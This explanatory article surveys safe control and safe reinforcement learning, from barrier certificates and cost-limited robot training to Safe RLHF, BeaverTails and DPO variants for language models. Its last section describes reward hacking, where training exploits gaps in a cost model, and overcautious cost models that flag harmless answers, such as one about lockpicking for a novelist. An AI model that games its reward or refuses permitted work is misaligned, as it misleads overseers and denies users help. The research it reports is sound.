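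UniQQ tightens its bounds by penalizing a certificate during training when its lower bound falls below the success rate in simulated runs. The tool still checks all the conditions afterwards, so an unlucky simulation can loosen the bound but cannot make it false. The penalty raised the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. In the pole-balancing task, Zhi and colleagues proved with certainty that the controller was safe with sensor errors of up to 0.01. With errors of up to 0.03, 207 simulated runs failed, and they could only bound the probability of safety. On all four test tasks, the simulated success rates lay between the certified bounds. The published bounds are averages over 10,000 starting states, though, so some starting states may be more dangerous than the averages indicate.

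Xue Bai of the Institute of Software, a co-author of Ren's, has also worked on probabilistic verification. Xue's 2023 theory of how likely a continuously moving system is to reach a given state inspired one of UniQQ's bounds. Xue and other colleagues had also proposed a method that, according to Tian and colleagues, treats the system as a black box and gives "probably approximately correct" guarantees. For example, if 6,905 randomly chosen runs all succeed, one can be 99.9% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand fails. The method needs no equations, which is a great practical advantage, but Tian and colleagues rightly call it unsound in the strict sense because the sample may have missed the dangerous runs. UniQQ's bounds do not carry this risk, as long as the description of the sensor errors is correct.

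### Larger systems, unknown dynamics and shields

Training with boxes makes the size of the network almost irrelevant, but the number of state variables still matters. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 boxes and six give a trillion. A program can skip boxes that the system never reaches and use larger boxes where precision matters less, but with enough variables there are still too many boxes to handle.

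The largest recent results avoid it by using special structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method applies to *monotone* systems, in which a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later. On a monotone road network, extra cars at noon can't mean fewer cars at one o'clock, so checking the most crowded corner of a box of traffic conditions is enough to show that the whole box is safe. This also requires that higher values are never safer than lower ones, which is true of congestion but not of a robot's position between two edges. Non-monotone systems can sometimes be rewritten as larger monotone ones. As in the work of Ren and colleagues, the neural network here is the certificate, so the 13,659 figure does not indicate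 how large a learned policy could be verified.

Alavi and colleagues also do without equations of motion. They query a simulator at chosen points, and under mild conditions the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The earlier *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) trains the certificate against a model of the dynamics learned from data. Both approaches are more practical than Trainify's when a machine can't be described exactly, but their proofs depend on the quality of the simulator or the learned model.

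A *shield*, one form of the safety filter, removes the need to verify the network itself. Jin and colleagues object that a shield needs the set of safe states in advance, which can take a great deal of computation to find. A shield that looks only one step ahead avoids this computation but may act too late.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues from Austria and Oxford deal with this by repairing the controller itself. Their controllers, like Trainify's, choose one action per box. When verification fails, their program goes back step by step until it finds a point where a different action would have avoided the danger. It then changes the action only in the boxes concerned. In a cruise-control task where the feasible region was known, verification and repair took about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's responses.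 Retraining with BBReach as the verifier took 25 seconds and changed 97%.

One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers, for a simulated car, had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 boxes, several of which the car almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the repair removed a rare but real danger or a false alarm. They also name higher-dimensional systems as the most important open challenge.

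Proofs therefore now scale to fairly large networks that control a few variables, and to thousands of variables in systems with a convenient structure, such as monotonicity. None of these groups reports a proof for a controller that works from camera images. A small 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image has 4,096 variables, and nobody expects them to be monotone.

### The model and the specification

All of these proofs, like the one for the railway crossing, hold only for their models. The certificate x² − 2.25 assumes that the robot removes 30% of its deviation at each step, but the deviation may grow on wet leaves.

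Engineers can address part of this problem by proving safety under a wider range of conditions. With λ at 0.01, the same certificate works for every factor between 0 and 0.99, so the robot stays on the path even if the leaves remove most of its grip. Engineers can also add software that compares the robot's movements with those the model predicts and stops the robot when they differ. Neither measure covers a hazard that nobody thought of, such as a collapsed path. But testing has the same weakness, and it can also miss dangers that the model includes, as may have happened with the car that had 1,000 clean runs.

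Specifying what counts as safe is a smaller problem for physical systems such as cars and robots. Kresse and colleagues point out that the safety requirements for these systems are often easy to state. For example, a car should not hit anyone, and a robot should stay out of a forbidden area. Someone may leave out a requirement, but the ones they include have clear meanings.

Barrier certificates are difficult to apply to language models. The state would be the text so far, and the action would be the next word or piece of a word. The number of possible texts of limited length is finite but far too large to search. A more basic obstacle is that nobody can say exactly which texts belong to the unsafe set. The fatal dose of a painkiller is useful information for a nurse and dangerous information for someone who plans to poison a relative, and it may be impossible to tell from the conversation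 which of them is typing. "Harmless" has no exact specification like "at most 2 metres from the centre", so an engineer cannot write down the second condition for a barrier certificate, which requires a defined unsafe set.

One workaround is to train a classifier that scores texts for harm and define "harmless" as a low score. This specification is precise, but a proof would only cover the classifier's scores, so any harmful text the classifier misses would count as safe.

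A more promising approach is to leave the word undefined and specify what the software around the model may do. Rules could bar an AI agent from deleting files outside one folder, or from spending more than 100 yuan without a person's approval. These rules are exact, so a conventional program can enforce them whatever the model writes. They don't protect against bad medical advice, because the text itself causes the harm.

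## Learning under a cost limit, 2020–2024

While some Chinese groups worked on proofs, others trained policies to keep a measured cost under a limit, without proving anything about the finished controller. Their algorithms do not need equations of motion and can train a simulated humanoid, but the limit usually applies to the average cost.

### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a robot can choose between two actions. Action A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and action B earns 6 at a cost of 1. The average cost may not exceed 2. As with the delivery robot's short cut, the best policy mixes the two. If it picks A with probability p, then

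expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

expected cost = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

The cost reaches 2 when p is 1/3. The best policy therefore picks A one time in three and earns 7.33 on average.

With a neural network in place of p, nobody can solve the problem in two lines. The Lagrangian method turns it into an ordinary reward problem by charging for the cost. With a multiplier λ, the quantity to maximise is

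(6 + 4p) − λ(1 + 3p − 2)

Action A now scores 10 − 4λ and action B scores 6 − λ. A scores higher when λ is 1 (6 to 5), and B scores higher when λ is 2 (4 to 2). They are equal at λ = 4/3, the only value at which a mixture of the two scores as well as the better action alone. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier λ as the price of violating the limit. In this example, raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 would raise the best reward by about 0.13, which is 4/3 times the increase in the limit.

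The algorithm has to find this price by itself. After each round of training it applies the rule

new λ = λ + η × (measured cost − limit)

and replaces any negative result with zero. The step size η sets how fast the price moves. With η at 0.5 and λ starting at 0, the robot picks A, overspends by 2, and λ rises to 1. It picks A again and λ rises to 2. Now B wins, the cost is 1 under the limit, and λ falls to 1.5 and then to 1, where A wins again. From then on the robot repeats A, B, B.

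The average over these rounds is exactly right, but in every round the robot either reaches twice its cost limit or leaves half of it unused. Smaller steps and policies that mix actions reduce these swings but don't remove their cause. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out that the Lagrangian method's guarantees apply only to the policy at the end of training, not to the policies along the way. They add that the method is slow because, in theory, each change to the multiplier creates a new reinforcement learning problem.

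A limit on average cost still lets individual runs exceed it, and even under the finished policy, one run in three costs 4. That may be acceptable if the cost is electricity. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object that limiting the average makes no sense for a car, which has to keep its distance from others at every moment because a single lapse is enough for a collision.

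In response, one group of Chinese researchers kept the limit on average cost and tried to hold policies closer to it throughout training, while a group at Tsinghua University replaced it with a condition on every state.

### Improve, then project

The first group built on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in the United States in 2017. CPO applies the cost limit at each update. It collects runs with the current policy and uses them to estimate the reward and cost of slightly different policies. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. The new policy must also stay close to the current one, because the estimates become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently.

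To solve this problem quickly, CPO replaces the true functions with simpler approximations. Yang, Ji and colleagues object in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) that no theory shows how large the resulting errors are, and that each update requires inverting a very large matrix. The Tsinghua group notes that early in training there may be no nearby policy that meets the limit, in which case CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost.

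Long Yang, Ji and colleagues at Zhejiang University, Peking University and Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen developed Constrained Update Projection (CUP), a method that splits each update into two steps.

1. *Improve the reward.* The algorithm looks for a policy with a higher estimated reward and ignores the cost. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current policy.
2. *Project back.* Among the policies whose estimated cost is within the limit, it picks the one closest to the result of the first step. It adds a safety margin to the estimate, which grows with the distance from the current policy.

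If the robot with two actions currently picks A one time in five, its average cost is 1.6. The first step might raise this to one time in two, with a cost of 2.5. The nearest permitted policy picks A one time in three, or slightly less because of the margin. The second step uses a multiplier to find that policy, so CUP still uses the Lagrangian method, but only in this step. Both steps use ordinary gradient methods and avoid the large matrix.

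CUP comes with a bound on how far a new policy can exceed the limit:

cost of the new policy ≤ limit + K × β × √(2χ) × ε

Here β is the weight of the safety margin, χ measures how far the first step moved the policy, and ε is the largest expected one-step error in the cost predictions. The cost limit holds only asymptotically, if β shrinks to zero during training.

The factor K makes the bound hard to use. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the simplest way of estimating costs, K is 9,900. With the estimator CUP is designed for, K also grows with the number of states, which is unlimited for a robot with continuous sensor readings. The first version of *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) had an error term that shrank as the number of states grew, and it described its bounds as tighter than CPO's. In the later version, the term grows with the number of states, and CPO's bound is a special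 case. The theory explains why small updates help, but the evidence that CUP stays within practical limits comes from experiments.

Long Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots on five tasks, ten times each, and averaged the last 500 rounds of training.

| Task | Cost limit | CPO: reward | CPO: cost | CUP: reward | CUP: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,030 | 120.8 | 1,744 | 99.1 |
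| Hopper | 83 | 876 | 76.6 | 2,026 | 80.0 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 18.8 | 42.1 | 33.4 | 23.3 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 327 | 26.1 | 1,067 | 19.9 |
| Humanoid, circling | 50 | 238 | 43.6 | 769 | 48.2 |

CPO exceeded three of the five cost limits, while CUP met all five and earned more reward on each task. A version of the popular algorithm PPO with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded four. On Swimmer it earned slightly more reward than CUP, 35.6 against 33.4, but its cost of 54.9 was more than twice the limit. The researchers also tried limits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 on Swimmer, and CUP's cost stayed near each one.

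These are strong results for controlling average cost, and they come from the method's designers. The humanoid's average cost of 19.9 had a spread of about 0.4, so some of its ten training runs probably ended above 20. CUP also does not close the gap in the two-action example, since a policy that costs 4 in one run out of three would count as a success.

### Safe in every state

The Tsinghua researchers work in the university's School of Vehicle and Mobility, which may explain why they dislike averages. They start from a function h(s) that is positive when the state s breaks a rule and zero or negative otherwise. For a car that must keep at least 5 metres from an obstacle, h can be 5 minus the gap in metres.

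Two cars are each 20 metres from a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow them by 5 metres per second every second. Both have an h of −15, so neither is breaking the rule. The first is travelling at 10 metres per second, so it can stop within 10 metres and is safe. The second is travelling at 14 metres per second and needs 19.6 metres, which would leave it 40 centimetres from the obstacle, so it is already outside the feasible region.

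Yu and colleagues capture this difference in a *safety value*, the highest h that will ever occur if the car follows a given policy from its present state:

V(s) = max{ h(s), h(s′), h(s″), … }

For a policy that brakes at once, the slower car has a safety value of −5 and the faster one 4.6. A value of zero or less means that the car never breaks the rule. The algorithm cannot wait forever to find out, so it uses the relation

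V(s) = max{ h(s), V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state. A neural network learns V from single steps by making its two sides agree, much as ordinary reinforcement learning estimates future reward. Control engineers call the underlying theory Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. Earlier researchers had combined it with reinforcement learning to find only the safest policy, which for a car may mean never leaving the garage.

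Yu and colleagues instead maximise reward subject to V(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state where this is possible. A single multiplier would again let caution in one state offset danger in another, so a second network learns a separate multiplier for each state. Where safety is impossible, the multiplier rises to a preset maximum, the reward has little influence, and training mainly reduces the violation as far as possible.

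The stricter condition again reduces the reward. In the two-action example, a limit of 2 on every run would rule out A and lower the reward from 7.33 to 6.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to follow a circle while staying between two fixed heights. Parts of the circle lay outside this range, so perfect tracking was forbidden. Over five training runs, their method ended with no violations and followed the circle closely wherever it was allowed to. An ordinary Lagrangian method tracked the circle better by breaking the limit. A method with a hand-designed barrier function stayed safe but only flew back and forth horizontally.

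### A test on two driving tasks

The same group's *Feasible Policy Iteration* applied the idea to driving tasks and removed the multiplier. Its algorithm repeatedly estimates the policy's reward, identifies the region in which the policy is safe, and improves the policy. The improvement step raises the reward inside that region without leaving it, and is meant to delay or avoid the violation elsewhere.

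To identify the region, it learns the function

F(s) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is zero if there is never one. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, F is 0.90 for a violation ten steps away and 0.37 for one a hundred steps away. The program treats values below 0.1 as safe, which corresponds to a violation at least 230 steps away. For a finite problem with exact tables, Yujie Yang and colleagues prove that the safe region never shrinks and that it converges to the largest possible one. With neural networks, the 0.1 threshold and the errors in F turn this proof into a reason for hope.

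In one driving task, adaptive cruise control, a car had to keep its distance from the car ahead within set limits. In the other, a car had to steer to stay in its lane. The researchers trained three policies separately for each method and spread starting states evenly over the region from which the car could stay safe. They drove each policy once from every starting state and counted the runs with any violation. They compared these policies with a conventional controller that used the equations of motion and planned far ahead. When run without having to obey the safety limits, this controller broke them in 21% of cruise-control runs and 43% of lane-keeping runs, so the limits did restrict driving.

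Feasible Policy Iteration had no violations in cruise control or lane keeping. CPO had violations in 4% of cruise-control runs and in every lane-keeping run, and PPO with a multiplier had them in 3% of cruise-control runs and 9% of lane-keeping runs. But SAC-Lagrangian, which also uses an ordinary multiplier, had no violations on either task. Its reward was lower than Feasible Policy Iteration's on cruise control and about the same on lane keeping.

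The driving results therefore show that feasible regions work, but give little reason to think that driving needs them. The driving tests were also small. Their percentages are consistent with grids of only 24 starting states for cruise control and 23 for lane keeping, so "zero violations" would mean none in about 70 runs per task. The difference was clearer on a quadrotor task, where SAC-Lagrangian broke the limit in 9% of runs and Feasible Policy Iteration in none.

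Other researchers have taken up the approach. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) calls reachability analysis one of the most widely used approaches to strict limits. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adapts the formulation of Yu and colleagues to diffusion policies, which build up an action step by step from random noise. The paper notes that the learned version only approximates the mechanism behind the theory and gives no guarantee by itself.

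The term "feasible region" has also become looser. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that changes a car's planned action at a junction as little as possible to bring it within such a region. The region consists of situations where the predicted total cost is below a threshold, so if that threshold is above zero, the car may still break a rule while inside the region.

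### Several robots at once

A cost limit is harder to stay within when several robots learn together. Suppose two delivery robots share a limit of 3 on their total cost, and each currently incurs a cost of 1. Each calculates that it can double its own cost if the other's stays the same, because the total would then be exactly 3. If both do so in the same update, the total is 4, which exceeds the limit.

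The robots can avoid this mistake by updating in turn, with the second accounting for the first one's new policy. This is slower, and somebody has to decide which robot gets the spare allowance. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe the general difficulty that each agent has to consider the others' rewards and safety while the whole system keeps changing.

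Gu, the review's first author, was at the Technical University of Munich and worked with colleagues at Peking University, Tongji University and two London universities. Gu and others also developed Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimization, which extends CPO to teams of robots. Kushwaha and colleagues still regard the field as young, and three of the five open problems they propose concern several agents. Some of these problems don't arise with a single robot. For instance, when agents compete, researchers first have to define a safe equilibrium.

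### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

The quadrotor, the two cars and the humanoid come from different test collections, with different limits and different versions of the rival algorithms. Peking University's Institute for AI produced two tools that make comparison easier. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a shared collection of simulated tasks. OmniSafe is an open-source library that puts many algorithms, including CPO and CUP, into one code base. Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai worked on both CUP and Safety-Gymnasium.

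Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. In a typical task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding marked hazards. Safety-Gymnasium reports reward and cost separately.

On the older Safety Gym tasks, CPO did badly at staying within its limits in both comparisons that included it. Yujie Yang and colleagues found it highly unsafe on three of four navigation tasks and SAC-Lagrangian highly unsafe on two, while their own method kept violations near zero on all four. Long Yang and colleagues reported that CPO and a closely related algorithm began training above the limit on two tasks. Yu and colleagues did not test CPO on these tasks, but they found that the reachability method again had the fewest violations and that methods with hand-designed safety functions hovered around the limit. Each team was presenting a rival method, however,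 and two of the three comparisons used only three training runs per algorithm.

Using the same tasks does not make results fully comparable. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which trains policies with a learned model of the world, used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but its experiments combined front and rear camera views and changed the state description to make learning easier. Scores are also hard to interpret without the cost limit, since a hopping robot allowed a cost of 83 has an easier task than one allowed 25.

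For the same reason, none of these benchmarks has a single record that sums up results in 2025–2026. The CUP scores for Ant, Hopper, Swimmer and the humanoid date from 2022, and the comparisons on Safety Gym's navigation tasks and the two driving tasks date from 2022 and 2023. These results show how the methods of that period ranked, not the best that algorithms can do in 2026.

### Violations during training

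Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, criticise methods that become safe only once training is complete. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own algorithm, which explores the border of the feasible region and so leads to more violations early in training than a more conservative method would.

The Tsinghua group replied with *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026). Their method starts with a rough model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The robot may take an action only if every state in that set is safe and leaves it with another permitted action. As it moves, it learns what its actions do. The program then assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar results, and uses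 this to rule out some possibilities outside the explored zone. This allows the zone to grow, and the cycle repeats until neither the zone nor the model improves.

The method had no violations on three small tasks. In the first, which amounts to pushing a cart along a line, it found the entire feasible zone in eight rounds. With a pendulum, it stopped after 14 rounds, having found 52% of the zone. The rest may have been impossible to explore safely, or the program's approximations may have limited the search.

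Success depended heavily on what the researchers told the program in advance. For the cart, they gave it the exact behaviour near the resting point and a figure of 1.73 for how quickly results can change between similar actions and states. Without the exact behaviour, the program found 0.04% of the zone. With a figure of 1.9 it found the whole zone, but with 2.0 it found about 1%. The cart task had only 6,355 combinations of state and action, and the time needed can grow with the cube of that number. So far, learning without a single violation has been possible only for toy problems that the engineers already know a good deal about.

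Chen and colleagues accept a small risk so that their method can handle larger problems. Their algorithm estimates the risk of future harm and compares it with a tolerance. In the simplest version of their rule, if the tolerance is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.06, the next action may add at most 0.04. If the estimate is 0.15, the next action has to lower it by at least 0.05. A correction step adjusts any action that breaks this rule. In simulation, the method had almost no violations during training and earned 23.8% more reward than the leading alternatives.

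### Costs written by hand

Someone has to decide what counts as a cost and how much of it to allow. Gu and colleagues warn that a loose cost function may fail to protect the robot, while a limit of zero can leave it with very little reward. Their review covers five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much training data it takes, what applications exist, how to test them fairly, and what challenges remain. They found few studies on data and testing, the two questions an engineer choosing a limit would most want answered.

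Reachability methods reduce guesswork because an engineer can state a minimum distance in metres instead of choosing an acceptable total of abstract cost points. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a cost of 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise does not distinguish a near miss from an empty road, whereas the distance to an obstacle shows the algorithm how close it came to a collision. But some harms, such as those in a language model's answers, have no physical measure, so researchers have to learn their cost from human judgements.

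### Simulation only

Gu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most applications of reinforcement learning were merely simulations that ignored safety, and that real-world use was still a long way off. The evidence for CUP and for Tsinghua's driving methods also came from simulations. The driving experiments used simulated cars whose motion followed equations with at most four variables for lane keeping and two for cruise control.

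Chen and colleagues, whose team included engineers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested their method on two tasks, both in simulation and on real robots. In one, an arm with seven joints picks a tomato while avoiding the other tomatoes and a moving obstacle that stands in for a person. In the other, a humanoid robot reaches for a fruit. Compared with existing methods, it raised the success rate by 30% and cut safety violations by 65%, though the remaining violations would be serious if the obstacle were a person.

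## Cost limits applied to language models, 2023–2025

In 2023, Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai and others from the Peking University group that developed Safety-Gymnasium extended the constrained Markov decision process from robots to language models, using a cost learned from human judgements.

The policy is now the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Each answer receives one reward and one cost, only after it is complete.

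### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to make language models behave as people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps.

1. *Imitation.* Engineers take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it further on questions paired with good answers.
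2. *A reward model.* Annotators compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network learns to give each answer a score R that predicts these choices:

   P( A preferred to B ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A lead of one point means annotators prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the one from the first step, because the quality of the text suffers if the algorithm optimizes only for the score.

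The problem arises in the second step, when annotators choose the better of two answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. To choose between them, an annotator has to decide how much harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness, and different annotators will decide differently. Training separate scores for helpfulness and harm and adding them with a fixed weight leaves that decision to the engineer, who has to guess the weight, just as the delivery robot's designer had to guess the penalty for using the pavement.

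### Two labels for every answer

For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the data set that accompanies the method, the Peking University group asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first check a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and "Controversial Topics, Politics". The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Annotators then rank several answers to the same question once for each quality. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness.

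The larger of two releases contains 333,963 safety judgements on 99,734 different question-answer pairs, since several people judged each pair. The pairs are based on 16,851 questions. Annotators also made 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. The raw material was largely American. The provocative questions came mainly from a collection by the AI company Anthropic, and the answers to the first batch came from Alpaca-7B, a small English-language model.

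Separating the helpfulness and safety labels was meant to make the annotators' work clearer. In a test on answers from the first training round, pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, against 62% when they gave one overall verdict. In the larger BeaverTails release, however, agreement on the separate rankings was only 62% for helpfulness and 61% for safety, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. Annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a single answer was safe.

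The trained models are better evidence for separate labels. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a model trained with separate labels to Alpaca-7B in 86% of comparisons for helpfulness and 83% for harmlessness. It preferred a model trained with a single mixed label to Alpaca-7B in 65% and 69%, respectively.

### A cost with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a *cost model*, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. Rankings alone would leave its scale floating, since adding 5 to every cost would change no comparison, and a limit needs a fixed point. Dai and colleagues therefore also use the safe and unsafe labels. They imagine an answer exactly on the border between the two, give it a cost of zero, and treat each label as a comparison with it:

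P( answer is harmful ) = 1 / (1 + e^−C)

A cost of 2 then means an 88% probability that annotators would call the answer harmful, and a cost of −2 means 12%. An answer is predicted to be harmful if C is positive and harmless if C is negative.

The group first wrote down the strictest possible aim, to maximise the expected reward while keeping C at or below zero for every answer to every question. They judged this too difficult for reinforcement learning and fell back on an average:

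maximise E[ R ] subject to E[ C ] + d ≤ 0

Here d is a safety margin. It was zero in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so in those two rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

A Lagrange multiplier λ again sets the price of cost, and the language model trains on a mixture in which reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The rule for λ differs slightly from the one for robots because it works on the logarithm, which keeps λ above zero:

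new ln λ = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d)

In the third round, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. An average cost of −1, two points above the limit, would have raised λ to about 1.08. An average cost of −5 would have lowered it to 0.92, giving helpfulness more weight.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples of instructions. They chose it partly because it gave harmful and harmless answers in roughly equal numbers, so improvement would be easy to see.

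In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers per question and annotators labelled them. The group then trained a new reward model and a new cost model, followed by a new language model. By the end of the first round, the model answered many of the original questions safely. From the second round on, researchers tried to get harmful answers from it and added the questions that produced them to the question set.

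Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation questions harmful, compared with 2.45% of those from the third model, Beaver-v3. Dai and colleagues also compared models in pairs and converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Human judges put Beaver-v3 ahead of Alpaca-7B by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

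The group also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one aim for the other, and even the middle weights improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did, according to GPT-4.

These are large gains, but the group wrote many of the evaluation questions itself and took others from its own attacks on the models. The training also covered only single questions and answers, and the evaluation did not test harmful requests spread over several innocent-looking messages.

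### Dropping the reinforcement step

Safe RLHF is expensive to run, because the reward model, the cost model and several other networks have to be in memory while the language model trains. Many successors therefore use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), an American method that trains a language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats the change in an answer's probability as the reward:

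R = β × ln( probability now / probability at the start ) + a constant

The constant is the same for all answers to one question, so it cancels out when two of them are compared. Training then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, without a reward model or any trial and error.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) is an early attempt to add cost limits, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as combining DPO with the gradual adjustment of a multiplier. *BSO* (2026) explains two later methods, SACPO and SafeDPO. SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then for safety. SafeDPO changes the data by swapping the labels when annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so that the safe answer is always marked as preferred. A refusal would be ranked above instructions for shoplifting, however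 clear the instructions were. SafeDPO also adds a safety margin for such pairs, which *BSO* criticises as a rule of thumb that does not follow from the stated objective.

Other researchers have extended the approach to models that accept images, where a harmless sentence can become dangerous when paired with a particular image. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps separate reward and cost models and reports the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods it compares. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses a form of DPO and tries to correct these models' tendency to give too little weight to the image.

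### What an average permits

Suppose a chatbot refuses 99 dangerous requests, at a cost of −4 each, and answers one with working instructions for a bomb, at a cost of 10. The average is −3.86, which is still below the limit of −3. The cost scale adds to the problem because it reflects how consistently annotators rank one answer as worse than another, not how much damage an answer could do. A gap of five points means that they would agree more than 99% of the time, so bomb instructions may score only a little higher than a vicious insult.

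Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), from ShanghaiTech University, the Chinese company SenseTime and Washington State University, use the term "safety compensation" for cases where a model meets a limit on average cost while some of its answers remain unsafe. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, they started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

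The RePO method replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the ordinary average is −2.5, which satisfies the limit. RePO's average is 2.5, so the penalty keeps rising. The paper compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two models and measures the share of safe answers in two ways.

| Starting model | Method | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
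|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

This is the most informative outside test of Safe RLHF. It confirms that the method makes models much safer, including one that did not exist in 2023. But GPT-4 still rated about half the answers unsafe, whereas the Peking University annotators found only 2.45% unsafe for Beaver-v3. GPT-4 was probably stricter, or judged answers to harder questions, since it also rated the untrained Alpaca-7B much lower than the annotators had. Safe RLHF also slightly reduced helpfulness on both models, as measured by the reward model, whereas Dai and colleagues had found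 a large gain. SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B in GPT-4's ratings but hardly helped Llama, so dropping the reinforcement step gives worse results on some models.

American researchers Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues have tried to strengthen the limit with a statistical test. They hold back some of the questions, train the model on the rest under a stricter limit, and then test it on the held-back questions. They release it only if the test shows with high confidence that the average cost is below the limit. Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost in the test is −0.2 and the costs have a standard deviation of 3. With 1,000 answers, the 95% upper bound on the true average is about −0.04 and the model passes, but with 100 answers the bound is about 0.3 and the program returns no model.

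That guarantee applies only to the average. The researchers also trained their cost model without the safe and unsafe labels, so a limit of zero has no fixed relation to what annotators consider safe. Dai and colleagues included the labels to establish that relation.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, look at the whole range of costs instead. Ideally, the new model's worst 1% of answers should be no worse than the old model's worst 1%, and the same should hold for the worst 10% and every other share. Their training rule adds up the improvements across these levels but ignores any level at which the new model is worse, so it encourages this result without guaranteeing it. Engineers can give the worst answers more weight. In tests on BeaverTails and on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, the method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and was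 about as helpful.

### Errors in the cost model

Every method so far relies on the cost model to recognise harm. In the third round at Peking University, the cost model put 86% of test answers on the correct side of zero. Random errors would matter little, but reinforcement learning reinforces answers that score well. If the cost model fails to detect a certain kind of harmful answer, training can make that kind more common. This is a form of reward hacking. Peng and colleagues had to choose the scales of reward and cost carefully to keep their models from producing meaningless text that scored well.

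Errors in the other direction make a model needlessly cautious. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the cost model classed a harmless answer recommending a locksmith as unsafe. It also classed a refusal to help someone break into government databases as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

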